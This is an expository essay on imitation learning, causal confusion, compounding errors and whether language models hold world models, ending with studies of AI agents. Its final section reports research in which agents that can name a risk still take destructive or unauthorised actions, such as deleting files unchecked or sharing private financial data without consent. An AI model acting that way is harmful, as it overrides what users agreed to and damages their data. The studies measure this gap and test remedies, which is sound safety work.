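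Overall, only about 17% of the players who give up the queen go on to win. A predictor without information about who is playing should therefore lower its estimate of the chance of winning after the sacrifice, and a program that picks the move with the best forecast will avoid it. The forecast is accurate if the model would go on to play like the average player in the records, but a player who knew the follow-up should make the sacrifice.

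### Braking because the brake light is on

In the two-box game, the model lacks a fact it needs. A model can also go wrong when it has every relevant fact, by relying on the wrong one. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive by imitating a person. Its camera shows both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network may learn to brake when the light is on, even though the light is an effect of braking.

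Ordinary tests would hardly reveal the mistake. Suppose the driver brakes for 50 consecutive frames in every 500 frames of video. A network that reads the previous action from the light and repeats it is wrong only in the frame where braking starts and the frame where it stops, so it is right 99.6% of the time. But when this network drives the car, the light is off at the start and stays off, so the car never brakes.

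Trained networks have also driven worse despite scoring better on the demonstrator's data. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and others that compared two networks of the same design in a realistic driving game. The network that also received the car's recent path had the better validation perplexity (0.834 compared with 0.989), but it drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the number of collisions varied widely. Perplexity as defined earlier cannot be less than 1, so the perplexity figures must be on another scale.

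De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in the video game Pong when they displayed the previous action on the screen. The imitator with this extra information had a lower loss on new demonstrations but scored fewer points when it played.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" proposes training a network that can ignore any chosen subset of its inputs, then finding out which subset it should ignore. One way is to let versions that ignore different inputs act and compare their rewards. The other is to ask the expert what to do in situations where the versions disagree. Both require information that the original recordings don't contain.

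Researchers have described this problem under several names. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) covers the common case where an imitator repeats its previous action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) finds that each variant has so far needed its own fix or expensive access to an expert, and describes the variants together as a persistent hazard of imitation learning. In the robot system it studies, part of the correct output also appears in the input, so copying is the exact solution to the imitation problem and no amount of data would prevent it.

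### Does acting well require a causal model?

A driving agent that brakes in response to the road rather than the dashboard still brakes correctly when the dashboard is covered. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove more generally that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if its regret stays low under a large enough range of changes to that environment. Regret is how far the agent's expected result falls short of the best available. As regret goes to zero, the approximation becomes exact.

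The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent bets on whether tonight's billing run will fail, and it should bet on failure when the probability is above 1/2. We want to find out what probability $p$ of failure its bets imply if someone deletes a certain directory. We tell the agent that with probability $q$ somebody will unplug the server, which makes failure certain, and that otherwise somebody will delete the directory. The total probability of failure is $q + (1-q)p$. We raise $q$ until the agent changes its bet. If that happens at $q = 0.375$, then

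$$0.375 + 0.625\,p = 0.5, \qquad \text{so } p = 0.2$$

The answers to enough questions of this kind show which variables affect which others, and how strongly. The agent has "learned" a causal model in the sense that its decisions contain the same information as the model. Its network need not store the model in a separate part.

The theorem does not show that a model with low perplexity has causal knowledge. It assumes an agent that still makes good decisions when any variable in the environment is changed, while perplexity is usually measured on text much like the training data. It also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as bets and diagnoses. Deleting a directory does affect the environment, but Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases because the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs.

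They also note that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but cannot help if the data leave the causes undetermined. For example, an agent must know how the two versions of the box game differ to forecast correctly how often a random pick wins in each, and it could not have learned that from the records.

A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), shows that whether an agent must learn how its actions change the state of its environment depends on the task. An agent that only has to get the best immediate result can be optimal without learning this.

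### Errors that build on one another

Most tasks take many steps, and a small mistake can affect everything after it. An unnecessary `ls` changes nothing, but if an agent moves into the wrong directory, its next twenty commands may act on the wrong files.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved how bad this can get. Suppose an imitator makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, as measured in situations that the demonstrator gets into. After a mistake, it may be in a situation that no demonstration covers, and in the worst case every later step is wrong too. In a task of $T$ steps, a mistake at the first step then leads to $T$ wrong steps, a mistake at the second to $T-1$, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is at most

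$$\epsilon\,\big(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\big) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le T^2\epsilon$$

An imitator that has a probability $\epsilon = 0.001$ of leaving the right path at each step, and can never return to it, takes about 4.9 wrong steps on average in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task. If it always returned immediately, it would average only 0.1 and 0.2 wrong steps.

Language models face the same risk. During training and scoring, a model continues the author's words, but in use it continues text it has generated itself. This mismatch is called exposure bias. One odd word can create a context unlike any in the training data, where the next word is more likely to be odd too.

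In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) measured how errors accumulate when the smallest GPT-2 generates text. They gave it the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and let it continue each to at most 512 tokens. They used a GPT-2 further trained on Wikipedia as a stand-in for the true distribution of text, and measured error as the divergence between the two models' probabilities. The accumulated error grew almost with the square of the length.

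Perplexity doesn't measure this growth because it scores each token after a correct history. GPT-2's average loss correlated at 0.9997 with its error per step on human text, but at only 0.40 on its own text. The first correlation is high almost by definition. Both come from comparing different lengths of text from a single model, so they don't show how well perplexity would rank different models.

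Comparing ways to pick tokens gives better evidence, since the choice of method doesn't affect perplexity. When GPT-2 always picked the most likely token, it made 61% more error than it would have if errors hadn't accumulated. Sampling tokens according to the model's probabilities led to 39% more error, and making the sampling somewhat more random reduced this to 25%. When always picking the most likely token, GPT-2 continued one passage about a naval blockade by repeating the same sentence over and over.

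### When imitation avoids the extra growth

Ross and Bagnell's bound describes the worst case for a given error rate per step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, find that an imitator trained on log loss can need fewer demonstrations than this bound suggests. Until the imitator first departs from the demonstrator, both are in the same situations. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the imitator is therefore as likely to depart at some point on its own path as on the demonstrator's. On average, it loses at most the total reward of the task multiplied by this chance.

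Let $R$ be the largest possible total reward, $n$ the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner could choose from. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the imitator's expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The length of the task affects the bound only through $R$. If each step can earn up to one point, the bound grows linearly with the length instead of quadratically.

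Even so, a low loss per token does not guarantee a small shortfall. If a task becomes twice as long and the excess loss per token stays the same, the total excess loss doubles. If $R$ also doubles, the possible shortfall quadruples, as before. Foster and colleagues get a better result because each longer demonstration also contains more to learn from, which lowers the loss per token.

The result also depends on conditions that text may not meet. The learner must be able to represent the demonstrator's policy exactly, and it should use the same parameters at every step, as transformers do. Writers also vary their words, and when demonstrators choose at random, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the sequence length. The growth is slower if no single choice matters much.

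In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitators did about equally well on tasks of 50 and 500 steps. But when a small GPT-2-style network had to close brackets in the right order, its results got worse as the sequences got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the more complex network needed for longer sequences. In all these experiments, the demonstrator was a network of the same design as the imitator, so the imitator could represent the demonstrator's policy. A language model trained on web pages may not be able to represent the policies of the people who wrote them.

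### Getting back on track

The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2023 that if each token is wrong with probability $e$, an answer of $n$ tokens is entirely correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. For $e = 0.001$, that probability is 37% at 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% at 10,000. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) replies that the formula holds only if errors are independent, while a transformer can read its earlier output and correct it. An agent in the wrong directory may see unfamiliar file names in the next listing and go back. People make such mistakes too, so logs of their work contain examples of recovery.

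A model's earlier mistakes can cause it to make more, an effect *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. In that paper's experiments, models had to look up numbers and keep a running total, according to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which also notes that larger models were no less affected. Asking the models to check their own work did not fully remove the effect. Showing them only the most recent turns helped, but that works only if a task doesn't depend on earlier ones. The effect disappeared when the models reasoned in writing before answering.

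Self-conditioning may be partly a case of self-delusion. Suppose half of all writers are careful and make an error on 1% of lines, while the other half are careless and make an error on 20%. A perfect predictor assigns a 10.5% probability to an error on the first line. If a person wrote that line and it contains an error, the writer is probably careless, and the predictor correctly raises the probability for the next line to 19%. If the predictor generated the line itself, the error came from a random draw and isn't evidence about a writer, but the predictor's error rate on the next line still rises to 19%.

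A more direct way to teach recovery is to let the learner make mistakes and have an expert correct them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) present an algorithm for this, DAgger, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learner acts while a program records the situations the learner gets into. The expert labels each situation with the right action, the developers add these examples to the training data and retrain the learner, and the cycle repeats. If the expert could recover from any single mistake with only a small, fixed loss of performance, the learner's total loss from its mistakes grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

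DAgger also counteracts causal confusion. When the imitator fails to brake for a pedestrian, the expert labels that frame "brake", although the brake light is off. After enough such examples, repeating the previous action no longer gives a low loss.

### What the demonstrator knew

Hidden information is harder to deal with than compounding errors or causal confusion, which both become less serious as the imitator gets closer to the demonstrator's true policy. In the two-box game, the predictor is already perfect, so it has no prediction errors to compound and no better clue to rely on. Foster and colleagues' guarantee does not apply because the demonstrator's choice depends on something the learner cannot observe.

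Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy in which the model learns from its own actions. This can correct its forecast, but the model still finds the prize only half the time because it doesn't know which box the prize is in. If the game continues with the same arrangement, though, a frog in box 1 shows that the prize is in box 2. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied tasks where the hidden fact gradually becomes clear in this way. They proved that learners trained on their own behaviour can recover better from early mistakes. Learners trained only on recordings often just repeated their past actions, and in several control tasks they did worse with access to the history than without it.

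An agent can sometimes discover the hidden fact by looking for it, but a demonstrator who already knows it has no reason to look. Foster and colleagues construct a task in which visiting a particular state would reveal which of two policies the expert follows. The expert never visits that state, so the recordings don't include it, and DAgger doesn't lead the learner there either. A learner that explored deliberately would need only a few attempts. Similarly, an administrator who remembers which jobs use which directories will delete an old one without first listing the scheduled jobs, and a model that imitates the administrator's commands will skip the check too.

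## Do language models predict what will happen, or only what people would say?

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks language models mimic people, who have a model of the world, but don't have one themselves. In an interview that Patel published in September 2025 as *Richard Sutton*, he said that a world model would let a system predict what will happen, but language models can only "predict what a person would say". On this view, a language model is like an apprentice who can copy an administrator's commands perfectly without knowing what they do.

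Patel objected that emulating trillions of tokens of internet text requires building a world model. He also asked whether next-token prediction was exactly what Sutton was asking for, a prediction that the system corrects when it turns out wrong. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, which is an action and not a prediction of what the world will do in response.

The two talked past each other partly because Sutton was making three claims at once. He holds that a language model does not predict what will follow its output, that nothing tests such a prediction, and that the model learns nothing when a prediction fails. Suppose an agent deletes a 40-gigabyte directory and this frees only 5 gigabytes of disk space. There are then three separate questions: whether the model expected 40, whether anything compared that expectation with the result, and whether the model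 will expect less the next time.

### Forecast, test and learning

Pre-training scores a base model on predicting the machine's responses in a terminal log as well as the commands, so the claim that there is no forecast is false if taken literally. For example, a program computes the line reporting free disk space from the state of the disk, so that line is not something a person would say. Zhu notes that the same training objective can teach a model to predict an action, its result, or the action that led to a given result, depending on the token and what comes before it.

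The model behind an agent also assigns a probability to each token of the machine's response before it reads that token. Software normally ignores these probabilities, but anyone with access to them can measure how surprising the response was to the model.

When Patel pointed out that one can ask a model what a user is likely to reply, Sutton agreed that it would answer. He denied that the answer was a prediction "in the substantive sense", because the model will not change if the user replies differently. But this objection is about learning, and the answer is still a forecast of the user's reply.

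He said that language models have no ground truth to be tested against, and no goal, so there is no right thing for them to say. Pre-training does have a ground truth, the token that came next, and in the parts of a log that the machine wrote, that token records what really happened. But pre-training is consequence-blind, so it never tests the model's forecast of what its own command would do.

Patel replied that a model post-trained with rewards on mathematics problems does have the goal of solving them. Sutton accepted this for mathematics, where one can compute what follows from an assumption. But he added, "The empirical world has to be learned", by which he meant learned by acting and seeing what happens.

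The claim about learning is the most accurate of the three. Developers usually keep a model's parameters fixed while people use it, so a failed forecast doesn't change them. Patel pointed out that models working on a mathematics problem often write that an approach is failing and start again with another. A model with fixed parameters can also revise its forecasts as its input grows. Suppose that on half the servers in the training logs, a running program keeps old files open, so deleting them frees no space. A good predictor starts with a probability of 1/2 that a new server is one of these. After one deletion frees no space, it should predict that the next will free none either, even though its parameters haven't changed.

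The system in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) relies on this ability. A language model with fixed parameters predicts how well proposed research ideas will work. The system then tries a few of the ideas the model rated highest and adds the real results to the text the model reads. This makes the model's predictions about further ideas more accurate.

Such learning lasts only as long as the results stay in the model's input. Sutton wants a system to store what it learns in its parameters, because the world is too big for anyone to teach it everything in advance. For example, an agent has to learn what its particular clients like, which may differ from what people like on average. Patel agrees that today's models lack this kind of learning but expects that developers can add it to a language model, while Sutton thinks they would do better to start without human text.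 Perplexity can't settle this disagreement, because it scores a fixed set of parameters and doesn't depend on whether developers plan to update them later.

### LeCun's exception

Yann LeCun reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He said in an April 2026 lecture that almost none of the systems now sold as agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that this might make them dangerous (summarised in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

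Unlike Sutton, who objects to imitation, LeCun objects mostly to the reliance on text. He explained his objection in *AI for the Real World*, an interview by Gamble, an investor whose firm has backed LeCun's company, AMI Labs. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two optic nerves together carry roughly two million bytes per second, for a total of about $10^{14}$ bytes. That is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read.

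LeCun also thinks that predicting every detail is the wrong task. If someone balances a pen on a hand and lets go, we can predict that it will fall but not in which direction, let alone every pixel of the next video frame. A system scored on the pixels wastes effort on details it cannot predict. He proposes making predictions in an abstract representation that leaves such details out. Log loss has a milder version of the same fault because it depends on the exact wording.

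LeCun told Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. But he made an exception for coding and mathematics, where he thinks reasoning consists of manipulating symbols. This large exception covers both the deletion of `old_exports` and the failure of the billing run, but not what the company's customers do when their bills don't arrive.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says it is contested whether language models have world models. It attributes to LeCun the view that models that generate one token at a time lack them in principle. One clear example of such a model with a world model would refute this view. Researchers have looked for one in artificial worlds small enough that they know every state and rule.

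### Boards and robots

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on 64 squares, and each new disc flips some of the opponent's. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in lists of moves. The lists included only the square where each disc went, not the board, the rules or which discs were flipped.

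After training on games of random legal moves, the model made an illegal top prediction only about once in 10,000 moves. Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a small separate network, to classify each square as empty, black or white from the model's internal activity. The probe was wrong on fewer than 2% of squares. When they edited the activity so that the probe classified one disc as the other colour, the model mostly predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

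A network trained only to predict Othello moves learned the consequences of those moves. The tokens don't record which discs a move flips, but the network had to work that out because the flips affect which moves are legal later.

However, a probe's success can be misleading, because a capable probe might compute the answer itself. Charles Jin at MIT checked for this in a language model trained on short programs that steer a simulated robot, along with their inputs and outputs. According to *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* in Communications of the ACM, a probe could recover the direction the robot was facing. Jin then changed the meanings of the programming language's commands to see whether the probe's readings would change to match. They did not, which suggests that the model itself tracked the robot under the original meanings.

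At first, Jin's model produced random instructions. By the middle of training, it wrote grammatical programs that steered the robot wrongly. About three quarters of the way through, its programs were correct for more than 90% of prompts. Learning the grammar must have lowered the loss a great deal before its programs worked, so a model can have much better perplexity than when it started and still write programs that fail.

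The philosopher Ben Levinstein takes a middle position in the same article. He thinks language models learn "abstracted hypotheses about how some components of the world work", and that these operate alongside shallower statistical rules. If he is right, asking whether a language model has a world model is less useful than asking which parts of the world that world model covers and when the language model relies on it.

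### Almost right is not almost a map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. They prove that if a model picks out exactly the legal next tokens after every possible sequence, it has recovered the rules. The result lends some support to the view that prediction requires a world model, but it does not hold for a model that identifies the legal tokens almost exactly.

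Their counterexample is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and, say, 1,000 rows. Players drop discs into any column that isn't full until the whole board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board, yet its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions. If the players choose columns at random, its log loss is also the lowest possible until the first column fills up.

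Vafa and colleagues therefore test continuations longer than one token. Their compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model predicts the same continuations after both. For example, creating an empty directory and then removing it leaves a disk as it was, so a model that tracks the disk should predict the same responses afterwards as it would without those commands. Their distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model identifies which continuations are possible after one but not the other.

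They applied these tests to transformers trained from scratch to predict the turns of taxi rides in Manhattan. The street map had 4,580 intersections, and each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as north or southwest. One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under slightly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks.

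All three models did well on ordinary measures. Their top prediction was a legal turn nearly 100% of the time, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination. But that model scored 0.10 on compression, where a perfect score is 1, and the random-walk model scored 0.50.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. To fit the routes, they had to include streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. To check whether a model with a good map could have produced this result through occasional errors, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's own error rate. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

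The practical test forced the model to take detours. At each turn, a program had a fixed probability of replacing the model's choice with the legal turn the model considered least likely. When that probability was 1%, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 66%, and at 10% it fell to 6%. A detour is an intervention in the same sense as in the box game, because someone other than the usual driver chooses the turn. The psychologist Edward Tolman showed in 1948 that rats that have learned a maze can take shortcuts they have never walked, but this model could not do the equivalent.

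The same study tested chat models on simple seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed everyone's seat. But it scored only 0.21 on compression, which means it often allowed different continuations after two sets of clues that meant the same thing. Most of these models had been post-trained, and all of them are now old, so the results are weak evidence about perplexity or current assistants. The taxi models are much better evidence because they were trained only on next-token prediction.

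### A good map and a lost driver

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas found a good map inside the random-walk model (*World Modeling in Transformers*, 2026). They could read the taxi's current position from the model's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They could also recover which intersection a legal move leads to in 89% of cases.

To test whether the model uses this map, they picked pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same destination, but in different directions. While the taxi was at one intersection, they edited the model's activity so that it represented the taxi as being at the other. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the move that would have been right from the other intersection. It never chose that move without the edit, and it chose it 8% of the time when they inserted a random intersection instead.

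The model fails because it loses track of its position. Training rides typically began 9 moves from their destination, while the pairs used to draw the map were typically 32 moves apart. Positions deep into a ride but still far from the destination made up 0.1% of training and 5.4% of the test. In these cases, the model's signal for its current position weakens. Because thousands of intersections share a few hundred dimensions of the network's activity, the signal for a wrong intersection can become stronger, and the model makes a move that would be legal somewhere else. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the signal for the true position, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

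Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that met at the same intersection. The model had the correct position at the intersection in every pair, including the 94 that failed the compression test. Its errors came later, on the difficult continuations. The test failures therefore reflected trouble with those continuations rather than a bad map.

But this defense does not apply to the models trained on purposeful routes. The first three columns of numbers below come from Vafa and colleagues, and the last from Beckmann and colleagues.

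| Training routes | Top prediction is legal | Compression | Valid routes at 10% detours | Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | almost 100% | 0.10 | 6% | 12.7% |
| Nearly shortest | almost 100% | 0.05 | 4% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 0.50 | at least 99% | 99.6% |

(Vafa and colleagues' own probe found the right intersection in 91% of cases for the shortest-route model. That figure counts positions along rides and so can depend heavily on busy intersections, while the last column counts each intersection once.)

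Perplexity would rank these models in the wrong order if each were scored on its own kind of route. The model with the best map would have the worst perplexity, because its routes are random walks, which are less predictable than shortest routes. Where a random walk has two possible exits, even a perfect predictor has a loss of about one bit, while on a shortest route the destination nearly determines the next turn.

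Human text resembles the shortest routes more than the random walks, because people mostly write down sensible actions. Few logs show an administrator trying every command to see what it does. On this evidence, a language model may be much better at predicting the consequences of things people usually do than of things they avoid. An agent that has just made an unusual mistake needs to predict the consequences of something people avoid.

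### Kepler without Newton

Othello moves and taxi turns follow rules that somebody could list, while a single law of physics covers motions that look nothing alike. Sutton doubts that training would find such a law. He told Patel that gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, finds a solution to the problems in the training data, and if several solutions work, nothing in the algorithm favours the one that carries over to new problems.

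Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws, turned each planet's coordinates into tokens and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token. On new solar systems its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 would be a perfect fit). Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by describing them as ellipses, decades before Isaac Newton explained them by a force:

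$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun and $r$ is the distance between them.

Vafa and colleagues tested which of the two the model resembled by training it further on a small number of examples to output the force on each planet. A system that already represented the masses and distances should need few examples, but the model predicted the forces poorly. They then used a program to search for the formula that best fit the model's answers, and it found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. When they gave a comparison system the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure found Newton's law every time.

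Part of the failure may be due to the training data. The formula for the force requires the planet's mass, but that mass hardly affects the planet's path around a much heavier sun, so representing it would have done little to help a model trained only to predict paths.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found other causes by changing the training. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. Their network therefore began with no information that interval 3,000 lies next to interval 3,001, and it learned the layout of space only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to them during training, so that it learned to cope with its own small errors. The planet's mass has no effect in their simulations.

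The result then depended on how many past positions the network could use. With the last 100, its activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, it encoded the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they give the planet's position and velocity.

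The network that looked further back, and had learned Kepler's ellipses, predicted the orbits more accurately because a long record averages out the noise. Choosing between the two networks by prediction error would have meant choosing the one that had learned less about force. These networks minimised squared distance, not log loss, so they have no perplexity, but the same point applies to it.

The choice matters once somebody acts on the system. Suppose a collision knocks the planet onto a new course. A network that computes forces needs only two positions from after the collision to predict the new orbit, while a network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions will be wrong until all 100 come from after the collision. Liu and colleagues speculate that only knowledge of the mechanism allows reliable prediction in radically new cases, but they did not test this.

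*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) questions the way Vafa and colleagues tested for physics, arguing that adapting a network in order to examine it can corrupt the physics it has learned. If so, further training on forces might have damaged the physics it was meant to reveal. The same worry applies to Othello, where Vafa and colleagues trained models further on small tasks whose answers depended only on the board. A transformer that had already learned to predict moves was no better than an untrained one at giving the same answer for two games that led to the same board (0.70 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect). When they trained the models to reconstruct the board, the results were often wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong boards frequently matched those on the right ones.

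That last result fits what next-token training rewards. Two boards with the same legal moves call for the same next prediction, so confusing them does not increase the model's loss at that step. The loss increases only if the difference between the boards affects later moves in the same game.

### Experiments with real results

These toy worlds don't show what a model trained on a large part of human writing can forecast. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested this most directly, using perplexity itself. It introduced BrainBench, a benchmark built from the abstracts of published neuroscience papers. BrainBench pairs each abstract with a version that has the same background and method but a different result, such as a brain region becoming less active instead of more. The version with the lower perplexity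 counted as the model's choice.

The models chose the real result 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for human neuroscientists. Base models did better than the same models post-trained for chat, so this ability came from learning to predict text.

This is hard to reconcile with Sutton's claim that language models can't predict what will happen. An experiment is an action, and its result doesn't depend on what anyone would have said beforehand. However, researchers write the background section of a summary after they have seen the result, so it may contain hints. The human experts read the same background sections, but a model that has read thousands of such summaries may be better at noticing the hints.

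BrainBench also does not show that models with lower overall perplexity make better forecasts. It compares one model's perplexity on two versions of a text, and the difference can be tiny. If both versions have 250 tokens and the model assigns the real one 32 times the probability of the other, their total losses differ by 5 bits, or 0.02 bits per token. The perplexities might then be 10 and 10.14. A gap of that size between two different models could come from how well they predict spelling or punctuation. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well on BrainBench as much larger models, which usually have lower perplexity.

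In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, a post-trained model, to answer as the participants in 70 survey experiments would. They compared the effects in its simulated answers with the real effects and found a correlation of 0.85. In a survey experiment, what will happen is what people will say, so Sutton's distinction doesn't apply, and a system that could only mimic people would be well suited to the task.

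Computer environments are closer to an agent's situation, because the model has to predict how a machine will respond to a possible action. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes two such systems. In RAP, a program searches for a plan and uses a language model to predict the state each step would lead to. With LLaMA-33B, a base model, RAP produced better plans than GPT-4 did by writing out its reasoning. In WebDreamer, a language model describes the likely result of each of several possible clicks on a web page before the system chooses one. This led to better choices than reacting to the page directly. Both results are indirect evidence about forecasting, since they measure the quality of the plan or choice and not the accuracy of each predicted state.

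The survey also warns that predictions written in words lose detail, such as exact positions and quantities. For example, "Deleting this directory will free up disk space" is a correct prediction whether the command frees 40 gigabytes or 5.

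## Do models act on the consequences they can describe?

A model can correctly predict that a command will destroy data and issue the command anyway. If asked, a chat assistant will almost certainly say that it is dangerous to run `sudo rm -rf /*`, which deletes everything on a Linux machine. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li et al., 2025) found that models that recognise such dangers mostly do not avoid them when they work as agents.

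### One record, three tests

Tang and colleagues used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools, so an agent's mistakes harm nobody. They ran several agents on the tasks and collected 934 records. They kept only those in which an agent had done something risky, then removed duplicates and unsuitable cases, leaving 328.

Each record became three tests. In the knowledge test, the model gets a short summary of the record and answers whether the agent's actions were risky. For example, the summary might describe an agent that deleted files without checking whether they were important, after a user with a nearly full disk asked for help. In the identification test, the model answers the same question about the full record, which includes the user's instructions, the agent's actions and the tools' responses. In the execution test, the model gets the record up to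 the risky action and continues as the agent. Another language model rates the safety of the tested model's next actions from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counts as a pass.

Nine models passed at least 98% of the knowledge tests, between 60% and 88% of the identification tests, and between 5% and 26% of the execution tests. The table gives the results for seven of them, and its last two columns show their execution results with two remedies.

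| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution | With safety guidelines | With a separate check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% | 50.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% | 49.1% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 82.0% | 8.5% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
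| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

The knowledge scores are less impressive than they look. The right answer was always "risky", so a model that called everything risky would score 100%. A summary could also reveal the answer, as with the files that nobody had checked. In the identification test, the model may have seen what the action led to, since a full record can include it.

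The execution scores don't measure how often agents cause harm in ordinary work, because every record came from a task in which some agent had already gone wrong. The strict pass mark also lowered the scores, but it doesn't fully account for them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average rating was 1.27, so fewer than half of its failures could have been near misses, rated 2. The tools and the judge were both simulations, and the models date from 2023 to early 2025.

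Neither Tang and colleagues nor the later studies of this gap measured perplexity, but their results still limit what perplexity can show. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same parameters in all three tests, and so the same perplexity on any given text, yet it passed almost all of the knowledge tests and less than a fifth of the execution tests. Even if low perplexity guaranteed that a model could describe a danger, it would not guarantee that the model would avoid it.

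The results don't show whether models with lower perplexity have a smaller gap between identification and execution. The closest evidence is a comparison with Chatbot Arena, which rates models by people's votes on their answers. Across nine models, the gap was almost unrelated to the rating (rank correlation −0.06), but this is a small sample, and votes on chat answers don't measure prediction. All nine models had also been post-trained, so their base models might behave differently.

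### A second look by the same model

Neither remedy in the table changed the model's parameters. The first added safety guidelines to the agent's instructions, which had only told it to complete the task. Among the eight models that Tang and colleagues tested this way, the average pass rate rose from 14% to 45%.

The second remedy was to use the same model as a checker. After the agent proposed an action, the model summarised the situation in general terms, and the checker looked for risky steps that the user had not confirmed. If it found one, it wrote a criticism and the agent tried again. With this check, the average pass rate was 69%, and a single round of criticism produced most of the improvement.

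The summary matters because details can distract the checker. In one case, an agent was about to send out private financial data. The checker flagged a problem with the data's date range when given the full record, but when given the summary, it flagged that the user had never agreed to share the data.

The checker judges an action before anyone has seen the result, so hindsight cannot explain its success. The checker and the agent are the same model, so the knowledge the checker uses must also be in the agent's parameters, even though it often doesn't affect which action the agent chooses. The model reliably uses this knowledge when it is prompted to identify what could go wrong, as the checker is, but not when it is prompted for the next step, as the agent is.

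Some of the gap remained, as 20% of final actions were still unsafe with the checker. On its own, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted unsafely in 81.7% of cases, and it failed to recognise 11.6% of risky records. If the checker had missed 11.6% of unsafe proposals and every second attempt had been safe, about 9% of final actions would have been unsafe. Either the checker missed more than that, or the agent sometimes responded to criticism with another unsafe action.

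Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, examined the internals of three open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters to find where the models' knowledge stops influencing their actions. Each scenario contained a task, a policy and an action that would complete the task but violate the policy. In one version, the model judged the action by answering ALLOW or BLOCK. In the other, it chose between that action and alternatives. In all 60 test scenarios, Gemma 3 correctly answered BLOCK but still preferred the prohibited action. Mistral Small did so in 35 and Qwen3 in 16.

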